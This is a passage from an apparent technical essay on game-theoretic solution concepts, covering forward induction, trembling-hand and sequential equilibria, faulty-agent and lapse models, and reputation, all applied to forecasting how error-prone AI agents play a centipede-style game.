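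In the reference game, this alone doesn't determine what player 2 should do. Two of player 1's plans begin with a pass, and each would be rational given some belief about player 2. Always passing is best if player 1 thinks player 2 is likely to pass at node 4. Passing and then taking at node 3 is best if player 1 thinks player 2 is likely to pass at node 2 but would take at node 4. At node 2, player 2 should pass if player 1 plans to always pass, and take if player 1 plans to take at node 3.

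Extensive-form rationalizability, which David Pearce introduced in 1984, adds a rule for choosing between such explanations. Players must attribute to their opponents the highest degree of strategic sophistication that fits the moves so far. Always passing makes sense only if player 1 expects player 2 to give up 16 at node 4, which no rational player would do. Passing and then taking requires player 1 to expect only that player 2 will wait until node 4 to take, which is rational if player 2 expects player 1 to keep passing. The second plan is more sophisticated, so player 2 attributes it to player 1 and takes at node 2.

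Player 2 now sees the pass as bait, whereas under common belief in future rationality player 2 could have seen it as a slip. The best reply is the same in either case, because player 1 will take 16 at node 3 whether the pass was bait or a slip followed by a return to rational play.

Battigalli and Siniscalchi show that extensive-form rationalizability follows when players are rational, strongly believe that the others are rational, strongly believe that the others strongly believe in rationality, and so on. A procedure by Makoto Shimoji and Joel Watson finds the resulting strategies. It works like backward dominance but deletes a dominated plan from the tables of all nodes, including later ones. In the reference game, it deletes the same four plans in the same order.

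### A game in which the two methods disagree

Perea illustrates the difference with a game that Bonanno also uses. Player 1 can stop or go on. If player 1 stops, player 1 gets a payoff of 3 and player 2 gets 0. If player 1 goes on, player 1 chooses *c* or *d* while player 2 simultaneously chooses *e*, *f* or *g*. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses *e* | Player 2 chooses *f* | Player 2 chooses *g* |
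|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses *c* | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses *d* | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Player 2 has no reason to choose *g*, because it always pays 0, while *e* and *f* pay at least 1. If player 1 expects player 2 to avoid *g*, going on pays player 1 at most 2, so player 1 should stop. Suppose player 1 goes on anyway.

Under common belief in future rationality, player 2 thinks that player 1 made a mistake by going on but will choose well from here. Player 2 also thinks that player 1 still doesn't expect *g*. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to choose *c*, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1, and player 2's best reply is *e*.

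Under extensive-form rationalizability, player 2 looks for a rational reason for player 1's move. Going on and choosing *c* gives player 1 at most 2, which is worse than the 3 given up, whatever player 1 believes. Choosing *d* can give player 1 4, but only if player 2 chooses *g*, so going on to choose *d* is rational only if player 1 believes the chance of *g* is above 2/3. If player 1 went on rationally, player 1 must therefore plan to choose *d*, so player 2's best reply is *f*.

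Player 1 made an error under either explanation. It either went on by accident or went on deliberately because it wrongly expected player 2 to make a senseless choice. Player 2 loses 1 by acting on the wrong explanation, so *f* is the better choice only if the chance of *d* is greater than 1/2. That chance is zero under common belief in future rationality and one under extensive-form rationalizability.

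The two concepts also differ in that the order of deletion matters for extensive-form rationalizability. Perea shows that if one deletes *g* in the first round but overlooks that going on and choosing *c* is already dominated, the Shimoji-Watson procedure can end with *e* instead of *f*. Players who use this concept must therefore agree on which strategies are more rational than others, and programs that ran the deletions in different orders could reach different forecasts.

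Under common belief in future rationality, changing who moves first can change the recommendation, even when neither player gains any information. If two players move one after the other and the second can't see the first move, the situation looks much like a simultaneous choice. But the second player has to believe only that the first will choose rationally from then on, and so may suspect that the first has already chosen badly.

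A player could also combine the two attitudes. In *Common belief in future and restricted past rationality*, Becerril-Borja and Perea define a concept in which players believe that opponents will choose rationally in the future and, in a restricted sense, have chosen rationally in the past.

### The same outcome, with different replies to a surprise

In the example above, player 1 stops under either method. Pierpaolo Battigalli proved in 1997 that extensive-form rationalizability always leads to the backward induction outcome in games with perfect information and no relevant ties, meaning that players are never indifferent between two endings that can still follow one of their own nodes. The strategies can still differ, because players may plan different replies under the two methods to a move that nobody expects.

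An example by Philip Reny shows how this can happen with perfect information. Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, describe a version with four nodes and two alternating players. The first mover can stop at the start for a payoff of 3. At its second turn, it can stop for 2 or continue, which yields 4 only if the other player errs at the last node. Backward induction has each player stop at every turn.

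Suppose the first mover goes on at the start. If it is rational, it can't be planning to stop at its second turn, where it would get 2 instead of the 3 it could have had by stopping at the start. It must be aiming for the 4, so it will go on again. By forward induction, the second player should therefore let it do so and then choose correctly at the last node. The first mover foresees this reply and stops at the start for 3, as backward induction predicts.

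In the reference game, player 1 gets 4 by taking at node 1 and 16 by taking at node 3. Player 1 can therefore sensibly pass at node 1 while planning to take at node 3, so forward induction gives player 2 no reason to expect another pass. Ghosh and colleagues confirm that backward and forward induction yield the same strategies in their version of the centipede game.

If payoffs tie, backward induction may allow several outcomes, and extensive-form rationalizability sometimes excludes some of them. Perea conjectured that extensive-form rationalizability never allows an outcome that backward induction excludes, even in games with simultaneous moves. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments*, cite later proofs of this conjecture for games in which the payoffs are common knowledge.

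They also show that forward induction relies heavily on that common knowledge. They let players disagree about which payoffs are possible, but only at high levels of belief about each other's beliefs. A player may then have a good reason for a move that the opponent can't explain as rational. After such a move, the opponent may expect anything, and the player can exploit this. As a result, forward induction may allow outcomes that it excluded when the players agreed. Predictions from backward induction reasoning survive these disagreements, although they fail Dekel and Gul's test, which adds a small chance of a different game.

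Battigalli's theorem is less reassuring about agents that err than it seems. It implies that player 1 should stop in Reny's game whichever method player 2 uses. But if player 1 continues by mistake, the outcome depends on player 2's reply, which can vary with the method.

### How people respond

Ghosh and colleagues tested which kind of reasoning people use. Fifty students at the University of Groningen, with little or no knowledge of game theory, each played 14 practice games and then 48 test games against a computer. The test games were six different games, each repeated eight times with a different picture to make the repetition hard to notice. In each game, the student and the computer took turns controlling the trapdoors that a marble fell through. Students earned a fixed 10 euros plus 4 cents for each marble they won.

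The computer often departed from backward induction on its first move. The experimenters told the students that it always played a best response to some plan it thought they had, and that it did not learn from earlier games.

Two of the six games, Reny's game and a centipede game, differed only in the computer's payoffs for stopping. In Reny's game the computer got 3 for stopping at the start and 2 for stopping at its second turn, while in the centipede game it got 2 and then 3. Forward induction advises the student to go on in Reny's game and stop in the centipede game, while backward induction advises stopping in both. Of the 50 students, 42 went on at least as often in Reny's game as in the centipede game, which looks like evidence for forward induction.

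A third game, Reny's game without the computer's first move, casts doubt on that. The student moved first and so had no earlier move to explain. Under both methods, the student should stop there. If students went on in the full game because of what the computer had given up, they should have gone on less often in the shortened one. Only six students did, four of them just slightly, while 24 went on more often. In a similar comparison between two games with tied payoffs, the choices of 12 students supported forward induction and those of 17 went against it.

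Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the students were thinking about risk. In Reny's game, the computer could stop at its second turn for a sure 2 or gamble on getting 4. In the centipede game, the sure amount was 3, which made the gamble less attractive. A student who expected the computer to gamble only when the sure amount was low would continue more often in Reny's game, without considering the computer's first move. Several students explained their choices this way. One described reasoning that did fit forward induction, saying they took more risks after noticing that the computer didn't assume its opponent would play sensibly.

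The paper concludes that its results are not conclusive evidence for forward induction. The evidence is arguably even weaker, because the instructions favoured forward induction. Students who know that the computer always optimises have no reason to treat its moves as mistakes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how people respond to an opponent that may have made a mistake.

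*What Drives People's Choices in Turn-Taking Games, if not Game-Theoretic Rationality?* (Ghosh, 2017) reports a follow-up with new payoffs, designed to make such effects of payoff size less likely. Participants again leaned slightly towards the forward induction choice at their first node. But when they described their strategies, they mostly mentioned their own attitude to risk and the attitude they attributed to the computer, and sometimes how cooperative or competitive the players were. Neither experiment gives much reason to think people consistently use either method.

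### Whether one error predicts another

Common belief in future rationality assumes that past errors don't predict future ones. However badly a player has chosen so far, everyone expects that player to choose well from now on, which Ghosh and colleagues call "relentlessly reborn optimism". In Battigalli and De Vito's terms, players who have failed to carry out their plans are as certain as anyone else to carry them out next time.

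In the reference game, this assumption can be somewhat wrong without changing player 2's best move. Suppose that player 1 errs on 1 percent of moves and that the errors are independent. After a pass at node 1, the chance of another pass at node 3 is still 1 percent. Player 2 would get an average of 4.28 by waiting, so player 2 should take the 8.

Now suppose that player 1 still errs 1 percent of the time at each node, but that one in five errors at node 1 leads to another at node 3. Waiting after an accidental pass is now worth 9.6, so player 2 should wait. Predicting player 2's best reply therefore requires knowing how often player 1 errs at node 3 after erring at node 1, which a test of average reliability alone does not measure.

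But if player 2 waits after every pass, a healthy player 1 has a reason to pass on purpose, which Asheim and Brunnschweiler call the backward induction paradox. Player 2 can guard against this by allowing that the pass may have been deliberate. But that lowers the chance of a second pass below 1/5, and if it falls below 1/7, player 2 should go back to taking at node 2.

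## Independent slips: trembling-hand perfection and sequential equilibrium

In 1975 Reinhard Selten introduced a solution concept in which every error is a slip, independent of the player's errors at other nodes, and all players know that anyone may slip at any node. Selten wanted to repair a gap in subgame perfection, but we can also use his construction to calculate how often agents can slip before the backward induction prediction fails.

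### Selten's perturbed games

Selten modifies the game by giving every move a small minimum probability. If the minimum is 1 percent throughout the reference game, a player who wants to take at node 3 can do so with a probability of at most 99 percent, and passes the rest of the time. The players choose their best strategies within these limits, knowing that the others face the same limits.

A perfect equilibrium, now usually called trembling-hand perfect, is a set of strategies that equilibria of such perturbed games approach as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero. The minimums can differ from move to move, and only one way of shrinking them needs to lead to those strategies. In *Lecture 4*, Weibull (2015) presents the idea as treating full rationality as the limiting case of bounded rationality.

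Although the probability of a slip goes to zero in the limit, slips affect the predicted equilibrium because they give every node some chance of being reached. A bad choice at an otherwise unreached node therefore lowers the player's expected payoff, and the players have to avoid it.

To make the slips independent, Selten assigns each of a player's decision points to a separate agent with that player's payoffs. He calls the resulting description of the game the agent normal form. These agents exist only in the analysis, so a single AI system that moves at nodes 1 and 3 counts as two agents.

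Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* shows that every perfect equilibrium is subgame perfect, but the reverse is not always true. It also shows that every finite game has at least one perfect equilibrium if the players never forget what they knew or did earlier.

The reference game has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, so that must also be its perfect equilibrium. A direct calculation gives the same result. Taking is better for player 2 at node 4, however large the minimum probabilities are. If player 2 slips there with probability *e*, passing at node 3 is worth 8(1 − *e*) + 64*e*, or 8 + 56*e*, to player 1. This approaches 8 as *e* shrinks to 0, while taking is worth 16. By the same reasoning, the value of passing approaches 4 at node 2, where taking is worth 8, and 2 at node 1, where taking is worth 4.

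### Beliefs about hidden moves

When players cannot see everything that has happened, trembling-hand perfection can rule out equilibria that subgame perfection allows. The nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set. To choose well there, the player needs a belief about which of those nodes play has reached.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, make these beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs that satisfy sequential rationality and consistency. Sequential rationality requires every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs. Consistency restricts the beliefs themselves. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that beliefs on the expected path come from the strategies by Bayes' rule, which divides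 the probability of reaching a node by the probability of reaching its information set. Off the path, both probabilities are zero, so the division is undefined. Beliefs there must instead be the limits of the beliefs that Bayes' rule gives for a sequence of strategies that approach the equilibrium and give every move a positive probability.

A small change to the game that Perea used to compare backward and forward induction shows what consistency does not determine. In the changed game, player 1 chooses between stopping, *c* and *d* in a single move. If player 1 doesn't stop, player 2 chooses *e*, *f* or *g* without seeing whether player 1 chose *c* or *d*. The payoffs are as before, so player 1 gets 3 by stopping, and player 2 should choose *e* if *c* is more likely and *f* if *d* is more likely.

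Player 1 stops in equilibrium, so player 2's belief about which move player 1 made depends on how likely each slip is. If player 1 slips to *c* once in a thousand games and to *d* once in a million, player 2 should be about 99.9 percent sure of *c*. If *d* keeps getting rarer relative to *c*, the belief approaches certainty, and player 2 plans to choose *e*. If *d* is the more common slip, player 2 plans to choose *f*. Each plan is part of an equilibrium that is both sequential and trembling-hand perfect.

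Sequential equilibrium relaxes Selten's requirement by using slips to derive beliefs but letting players choose as if nobody will slip again. In a perfect equilibrium, a player's strategy must also be a best reply while slips are still possible. Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine (1987), in *On the Robustness of Equilibrium Refinements*, describe a game where the two concepts differ. Two players simultaneously choose *L* or *R*, and each gets 1 if both choose *L* and nothing otherwise. Both choosing *R* is a sequential equilibrium, because neither player can gain by switching alone. But it isn't perfect, because *L* is the better choice if there is any chance that the other player will slip to *L*.

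Such differences depend on special payoffs. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen combine their own theorem with one by Blume and Zame to show that perfect and sequential equilibria coincide for almost all payoffs.

In the reference game, each information set contains a single node, so the mover always knows which node play has reached. Sequential rationality then requires only that each player choose the best action at every node given what comes later, so both players again take whenever they move.

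### When the slip rate stays fixed

To forecast what AI agents will do when they make the wrong move at a fixed rate, such as once in twenty turns, one can solve Selten's perturbed game without taking the limit as the error probability goes to zero. Suppose each agent makes its intended move with probability 1 − *e* and the other move with probability *e*, independently at every node. Everyone knows *e*, which is below one half.

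At node 4, player 2 intends to take, so passing at node 3 is worth 8 + 56*e* to player 1. Taking at node 3 is worth 16, so player 1 intends to take there as long as the slip rate *e* is below 1/7, or about 14.3 percent.

At node 2, player 2 then expects 4 from passing, unless player 1 slips at node 3. A slip there leads to node 4, which is worth 32(1 − *e*) + 16*e* to player 2, who may slip too. The average value of passing is therefore 4 + 28*e* − 16*e*². Even at a slip rate of 1/7, this is only 7.67, less than the 8 from taking, so player 2 takes.

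If player 1 passes at node 1, they get only 2 unless player 2 slips at node 2. Reaching node 3 is worth at most 16 to player 1, because passing there is no better than taking. Passing at node 1 is therefore worth at most 2 + 14*e*, which is less than the 4 from taking if the slip rate *e* is under 1/7. So every player intends to take when the slip rate is below the threshold.

Just above the threshold, player 1 prefers to pass at node 3, which changes the earlier decisions. At a slip rate of 15 percent, passing at node 2 is worth 25.76 to player 2, against 8 for taking. Passing at node 1 is worth 14.19 to player 1, against 4 for taking. At every node except the last, the player intends to pass, and this remains true up to a slip rate of one half. The table gives the chance of each ending, in percent.

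| Ending | Slip rate 1% | Slip rate 14% | Slip rate 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at node 1 | 99.00 | 86.00 | 15.00 |
| Player 2 takes at node 2 | 0.99 | 12.04 | 12.75 |
| Player 1 takes at node 3 | 0.01 | 1.69 | 10.84 |
| Player 2 takes at node 4 | under 0.01 | 0.24 | 52.20 |
| Player 2 passes at node 4 | under 0.01 | 0.04 | 9.21 |

When the slip rate rises from 14 to 15 percent, player 1's average payoff rises from 3.99 to 12.66 and player 2's from 1.97 to 19.78. Both agents do better when both are slightly less reliable, because each then has reason to give the other a turn. A forecaster's small error in measuring the slip rate is therefore harmless at 1 percent but can reverse the prediction near 14 percent.

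The agents may also differ in reliability. If only player 2 slips, and does so 15 percent of the time, player 1 will pass at node 3 and both players will pass at the earlier nodes. If only player 1 slips, and does so 20 percent of the time, player 1 still intends to take at node 3, because player 2 is sure to take at node 4. But player 2 passes at node 2, because the chance of a slip at node 3 makes passing worth 9.6 on average, compared with 8 for taking. Player 1 foresees this and passes at node 1, for an average of 14.4 instead of 4. Player 1 benefits here from a reputation for slipping, because player 2 responds to the slip rate it attributes to player 1. A player 1 that never slipped but was thought to would do better still.

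### Longer games and other payoffs

If each pass doubles both pots, the threshold slip rate is 1/7 however long the game is, even though a longer game gives the players more chances to slip.

A mover who can take an amount *T* gets *T*/2 by passing if the opponent takes next. If the opponent slips and passes, which happens with probability *e*, the mover can take 4*T*. Passing is therefore worth about *T*/2 + 3.5*eT*, which is less than *T* when *e* is below 1/7. Waiting for several slips doesn't help, because each one multiplies the prize by four but happens less than one time in seven. The comparison is the same at the second-to-last node, where the mover also gets 4*T* if the opponent passes at the last node.

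When the slip rate is above 1/7, everyone except the last mover again intends to pass, but in a long game someone usually takes by accident and ends the game before the last node. With a hundred nodes and a slip rate of 15 percent, play reaches the last node about once in ten million games, and the game ends on average around the seventh node.

The threshold depends on how quickly the payoffs grow. Suppose a mover gets *a* by taking now, *b* if the opponent takes next, and *c* by taking on their next turn. If we ignore the mover's own later slips, taking now is better when the opponent's slip rate is below (*a* − *b*)/(*c* − *b*). With payoffs of 4, 2 and 16, the threshold is 1/7. If *c* were 8 instead of 16, it would be 1/3, so the agents could slip much more often without changing the forecast.

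### Whether to plan for one's own slips

Player 2's calculation at node 2 includes the term 16*e*² because player 2 may slip at node 4. Trembling-hand perfection includes such terms because it treats the player's later self as another agent that can slip. Quasi-perfect equilibrium, which Eric van Damme introduced in *A relation between perfect equilibria in extensive form games and proper equilibria* (1984), leaves them out. Its players allow for slips by others but plan as if they themselves will make no more.

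Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, use two small games to show that each approach has an awkward consequence. In one, player 1 can either let player 2 choose between a payoff of 1 for both players and 0 for both, or keep that choice and make it later. If player 1 thinks player 2 is less likely to slip than player 1 is, handing over the choice can be part of a perfect equilibrium. But handing it over is weakly dominated, because keeping the choice and then choosing correctly is never worse and is better if player 2 slips. Jean-François Mertens concluded from such cases that quasi-perfect equilibrium is a much better concept.

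The other game has a single player, who can take 1 immediately or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0. Quasi-perfection permits moving on, because the player expects to choose correctly at the second choice. Blume and Meier find this odd, since someone who might make a mistake gains nothing by delaying. Perfection requires the player to take the 1 immediately.

They propose a compromise, perfect quasi-perfect equilibrium, in which players consider their own later slips but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' slips. It gives the sensible answer in both games. It cannot refine both older concepts, because in a third game no strategies are both perfect and quasi-perfect.

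When slip rates are fixed, the choice between these approaches can change a decision in the reference game. Suppose player 1 slips 15 percent of the time and player 2 slips 10 percent of the time. Player 1 will intend to take at node 3. If player 2 ignores its own slips, passing at node 2 appears worth 8.2, so it passes. If it allows for its own possible slip at node 4, passing is worth 7.96, so it takes.

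The loss from getting this wrong is only 0.04, but it could be large in a game where the agent's own later slip would be disastrous. If an AI agent's slip rate is known from testing, it is hard to see why the agent should leave it out of its plans. Mertens's objection also has less force here. Handing a decision to a more reliable agent can be a good idea, and it looks dominated only if we assume that the first agent would carry out its plan perfectly.

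### Proper equilibrium

Trembling-hand perfection allows any mistake to be more common than any other, as long as all of them become rare. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) adds that a mistake that reduces the player's payoff more must be much rarer than one that reduces it less, with the ratio of their probabilities approaching zero in the limit.

This settles player 2's choice in the version of Perea's game where player 1 chooses between stopping, *c* and *d* in one move. Trembling-hand perfection allowed both *e* and *f*. Since player 2 won't choose *g*, player 1 loses one unit by slipping to *c* and two by slipping to *d*. Player 2 should therefore assume that any slip was to *c* and choose *e*.

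In the reference game, proper equilibrium leads to taking even if slips apply to whole plans instead of single moves. Always passing is a worse mistake for player 1 than passing once and then taking, because player 2 would rarely pass at node 4. After a pass at node 1, player 2 should therefore expect player 1 to take at node 3. *Proper rationalizability and backward induction* (1999) generalises the idea by assuming that players tremble "more or less rationally" in Myerson's sense, without requiring an equilibrium. In generic games of perfect information, this assumption yields the backward induction outcome. How strongly an AI agent's error rate depends on the payoff it would lose is a separate, empirical question.

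### Common knowledge with vanishing slips

Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, use common knowledge of rationality to describe equilibria with slips, even though any ordinary chance of error defeats the premise of Aumann's theorem. They replace the series of slip rates that approach zero with infinitesimal slip probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Play can then reach every node, so a best choice is well defined everywhere, but the slips change average payoffs by less than any ordinary amount.

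In Halpern and Moses's model, each state of the world specifies one complete course of play. A player is locally rational if each move is the best one at that point, with everything else held fixed, including the player's own later slips. Moves with infinitesimal probability do not count against the player. Players can therefore be locally rational in every state, even those where they slip, and this can be common knowledge.

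They prove that a set of strategies is a perfect equilibrium exactly when there is a model of this kind in which the strategies differ from it only infinitesimally and local rationality is common knowledge. For quasi-perfect equilibrium, rationality instead requires that the player's whole plan from each decision point on be the best available if the player carries it out without slipping.

Sequential equilibrium requires only that players be approximately rational, meaning that no alternative is better by more than some infinitesimal amount. Under this standard, judging single moves gives the same result as judging whole plans. In the game with *L* and *R*, a player who expects the other to choose *R* gains only an infinitesimal amount by switching to *L*, so both players choosing *R* meets the approximate standard but not the exact one.

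The exception for slips covers only infinitesimal error rates, so it does not extend to an agent that errs 1 percent of the time. The calculation with a fixed slip rate instead assumes common knowledge that each player intends the best move given that rate and that slips are independent. An agent can satisfy this condition even if it sometimes sends the wrong move.

Halpern and Moses also note that the choice of infinitesimal probabilities for slips hardly affects beliefs at information sets on the expected path, but completely determines beliefs off that path. So two theorists could agree that errors are vanishingly rare and still disagree about what a player should believe after one occurs.

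### Which small errors to admit

Fudenberg and colleagues base a general criticism on this dependence. An analyst's model is only approximately right, so the analyst should hesitate to use perfection to reject an equilibrium that would be acceptable in models arbitrarily close to it.

They keep the order of moves fixed but allow a small chance that the payoffs are very different from those in the model. An equilibrium passes their test if it is the limit of strict equilibria of these games as that chance goes to zero. An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is the only best reply to the other players' strategies, apart from variations that the player's own earlier moves make irrelevant. The result depends on what the players may know about the unusual payoffs.

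Suppose first that one player may know something about another's payoffs that the other doesn't. Rosenthal's million-dollar example shows how much this assumption permits. In the example, player 2 threatens to give up a dollar and leave both players with nothing. Suppose there is also one chance in a billion that the payoffs are different, so that player 1 gains by giving player 2 the choice, and player 2 would lose a dollar by choosing what is normally sensible. Only player 1 knows which payoffs apply.

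Player 1 can then stop under the usual payoffs and continue under the rare ones. If player 2 gets to choose, it can infer that the rare payoffs apply, so it makes the choice that would normally leave both with nothing. Subgame perfection excluded this threat, but a one-in-a-billion doubt about the payoffs makes it rational. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that some doubts of this kind can justify every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, in any finite game where the players remember their own past moves and information.

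If players always know their own payoffs and their private information is independent, the threat disappears, because player 2 knows that a dollar is better than nothing. But some equilibria that are not subgame perfect remain, because a player who has deviated from the equilibrium once may do so again.

Reny's game, where backward induction has both players stop at every turn, is an example. Suppose there is a tiny chance that the first mover's payoffs make it want to continue every time, and that this is more likely than a single slip to be why it continued. The second player should then respond to the first unexpected move by letting the game continue. An ordinary first mover still stops at the start, since continuing and then stopping would give it 2 instead of 3. The forecast for the first move is therefore unchanged, but the one for play after an error is the opposite of Selten's. Fudenberg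 and colleagues observe that Selten used the agent normal form "precisely to rule out such correlated trembles."

They then let the private information be correlated between players, which can make still more equilibria acceptable. One reason they give for the correlation is that players may have learned game theory at the same school or from similar teachers, so a surprise from one player would be evidence about another. More recently, *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies* (Dilmé, 2025) defines a version of sequential equilibrium using slightly altered payoffs and a small probability that a player is a faulty type.

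This criticism does not change the prediction for node 1 of the reference game. As the doubts vanish, only Nash equilibrium outcomes can remain, and player 1 takes at once in every Nash equilibrium of that game. But this argument depends on holding the game fixed while the doubts shrink. Fudenberg and colleagues contrast their approach with research on reputation, which holds the doubt fixed and lengthens the game. If the game is long enough, a fixed doubt can produce equilibrium outcomes that are not Nash equilibrium outcomes of the original game.

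## Errors that last: lapses and faulty agents

When slips are independent, player 1 learns nothing about node 4 from a mistaken pass at node 2. But if a single fault makes player 2 pass at both nodes, a pass at node 2 gives player 1 reason to expect another at node 4. A healthy player 2 can then pass on purpose to look faulty. In the reference game, these effects together reduce the error rate that overturns the backward induction prediction from about 14 percent to about 2 percent.

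### One agent that may be faulty

Suppose player 1 is healthy and everyone knows it. With probability *p*, player 2 is a faulty type that always passes, and otherwise player 2 is healthy. Player 2 knows its own type, player 1 knows only *p*, and neither player slips. One can find the sequential equilibrium by working backwards while tracking player 1's beliefs about player 2.

At node 4, a healthy player 2 takes and a faulty one passes. By the same comparison as for slips, player 1 should therefore pass at node 3 only if it now thinks player 2 is faulty with probability at least 1/7.

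At node 2, a healthy player 2 can't always make the same move when *p* is below 1/7. If it always took, only a faulty player 2 would pass. Player 1 would then answer every pass with another pass, so a healthy player 2 would do better to wait for 32 than to take 8. If a healthy player 2 always passed, player 1 would learn nothing from the pass and would take at node 3, leaving player 2 with 4 instead of 8.

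In equilibrium, a healthy player 2 therefore passes at node 2 with a probability *s* that makes player 1's belief in the fault 1/7 after a pass. By Bayes' rule, that belief is *p*/(*p* + (1 − *p*)*s*), so *s* = 6*p*/(1 − *p*). Player 1 is then indifferent at node 3 and passes there with probability 1/7. This makes a healthy player 2 indifferent at node 2, because passing gives 4 with probability 6/7 and 32 with probability 1/7, for an average of 8, the same as taking.

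The chance of a pass at node 2 is 7*p*, with *p* from the faulty type and 6*p* from healthy imitators. Reaching node 3 is worth 16 to player 1, so passing at node 1 is worth 2(1 − 7*p*) + 16 × 7*p*, or 2 + 98*p*. Taking at node 1 is worth 4, so passing is better when *p* is above 1/49, or about 2 percent.

The table gives the chance of each ending, in percent, followed by the average payoffs.

| | *p* = 1% | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
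|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at node 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 takes at node 2 | 0 | 65 | 0 |
| Player 1 takes at node 3 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Player 2 takes at node 4 | 0 | 4.3 | 80 |
| Player 2 passes at node 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 20 |
| Player 1's payoff | 4 | 6.9 | 19.2 |
| Healthy player 2's payoff | 1 | 8 | 32 |

With independent slips at a rate of 5 percent, player 1 would still take at node 1 in 95 percent of games, but with a 5 percent chance that player 2 has a lasting fault, player 1 never takes there. Most of the passes at node 2 come from healthy agents. A healthy player 2 gets 8 instead of 1 because player 1 suspects it may be faulty, so its operator might prefer not to prove that it is reliable.

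Lengthening the game weakens the prediction further. Suppose we add two more moves and the pots keep doubling. The last four nodes are then the game we have just solved, so player 1 is willing to pass at node 3 if the fault seems at least 1/49 likely. A healthy player 2 can therefore pass more often at node 2 without deterring player 1 from passing at node 3, and the total chance of a pass at node 2 rises to 49*p*. Player 1 needs that chance to be at least 1/7, so player 1 passes at node 1 once *p* exceeds 1/343, or about 0.3 percent. Every further pair of moves divides the threshold by seven. In a ten-node game it is 1/16,807, whereas the threshold for independent slips stays at 1/7 however long the game is.

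### When either agent may be faulty

Now suppose each player independently has the same chance *p* of being faulty. However small *p* is, there is no longer an equilibrium in which a healthy player 1 is certain to take at node 1.

If a healthy player 1 always took, a pass would prove that player 1 was faulty and would pass again at node 3. A healthy player 2 would then pass too, planning to take 32 at node 4, and a faulty player 2 would also pass. But then a healthy player 1 could do better by passing at node 1 and taking 16 at node 3 than by taking 4 immediately.

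In equilibrium, a healthy player 1 passes often enough that player 2, after a pass, thinks there is a 1/7 chance that player 1 is faulty. When *p* is below 1/49, a healthy player 1 passes with probability 6*p*/(1 − *p*), the same formula as for player 2's imitation. If *p* is 1 percent, 7 percent of games continue past node 1, and player 2 passes in one-seventh of those.

The backward induction forecast is therefore never exactly right in this version, but it is nearly right when faults are rare enough. When the probability of a fault is above 1/49, a healthy player 1 always passes at node 1, just as when only player 2 could be faulty. These figures assume that the two faults are independent, which is doubtful if both agents run the same model.

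### Lapses that may end

A lapse may last until the agent's next turn. Suppose player 2 lapses at node 2 in 2 percent of games and passes by mistake. With some probability, the lapse continues to node 4, where player 2 passes again. If the lapse has ended, the chance of a new mistake at node 4 is 2 percent. Player 1 never errs.

If player 2 always takes at node 2 except during a lapse, a pass there must be a mistake. Let *c* be the chance that the lapse continues. Player 1 should then expect a second pass from player 2 with probability *c* + 0.02(1 − *c*). When *c* is above about 1/8, this probability exceeds 1/7, and player 1's best move at node 3 is to pass. This holds even if no one imitates a lapse and player 2 plays node 2 correctly 98 percent of the time.

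Player 1's opening move changes only if lapses are much more persistent. Once player 1 is ready to pass at node 3, player 2 has a reason to pass at node 2 on purpose, which makes a pass weaker evidence of a lapse. If half of all lapses last, the total chance of a pass at node 2 rises to only about 8 percent in equilibrium, and player 1 still takes at node 1. Player 1 starts to pass there only if about nine in ten lapses last. At a 2 percent error rate, moderately persistent lapses therefore change play after a mistake but not the first move, which backward induction still predicts correctly.

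### Reputation in repeated games

In a repeated game, rational players can imitate a faulty type for hundreds of rounds. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) explains cooperation this way. In its model, there is a small probability δ that one player, ROW, can play only tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Otherwise ROW is rational. The other player, COL, is rational but doesn't know which kind of ROW it faces.

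If ROW defects after COL has cooperated, ROW reveals that it isn't playing tit-for-tat. Its rationality becomes common knowledge, and by the usual backward induction, both players then defect for the rest of the game. When many rounds remain, ROW loses more from this than it can gain from one defection, so a rational ROW behaves like tit-for-tat. COL can cooperate until ROW first defects. COL then earns the full reward for cooperation if ROW plays tit-for-tat, and is exploited in at most one round if ROW is rational.

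Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on δ but not on the length of the game. Both players therefore cooperate in most rounds of a long enough game. If we also exclude any equilibrium when another would leave one player better off and the other no worse off, all the defections come near the end.

The guarantee needs a very long game when δ, the chance that ROW plays tit-for-tat, is small. For the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, the formula from Kreps and colleagues rules out defection while more than 3 + 6/δ rounds remain. If δ is 1 percent, that is 603 rounds, so the proof doesn't rule out defection in the ten-round game. The true figure may be much lower, because the bound is loose. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, ROW is certain to play tit-for-tat, so COL should defect only in the last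 round, but the bound allows defection in the last ten.

They also show that cooperation can survive when both players know that nothing is wrong with ROW. Suppose COL knows that ROW is rational, but ROW isn't sure that COL knows. ROW still plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving COL, and COL pretends to be deceived because cooperation pays. Doubts at higher levels can have the same effect. Testing an agent and privately telling its opponent that the agent is rational may therefore not restore the backward induction outcome, because the test result would have to be common knowledge.

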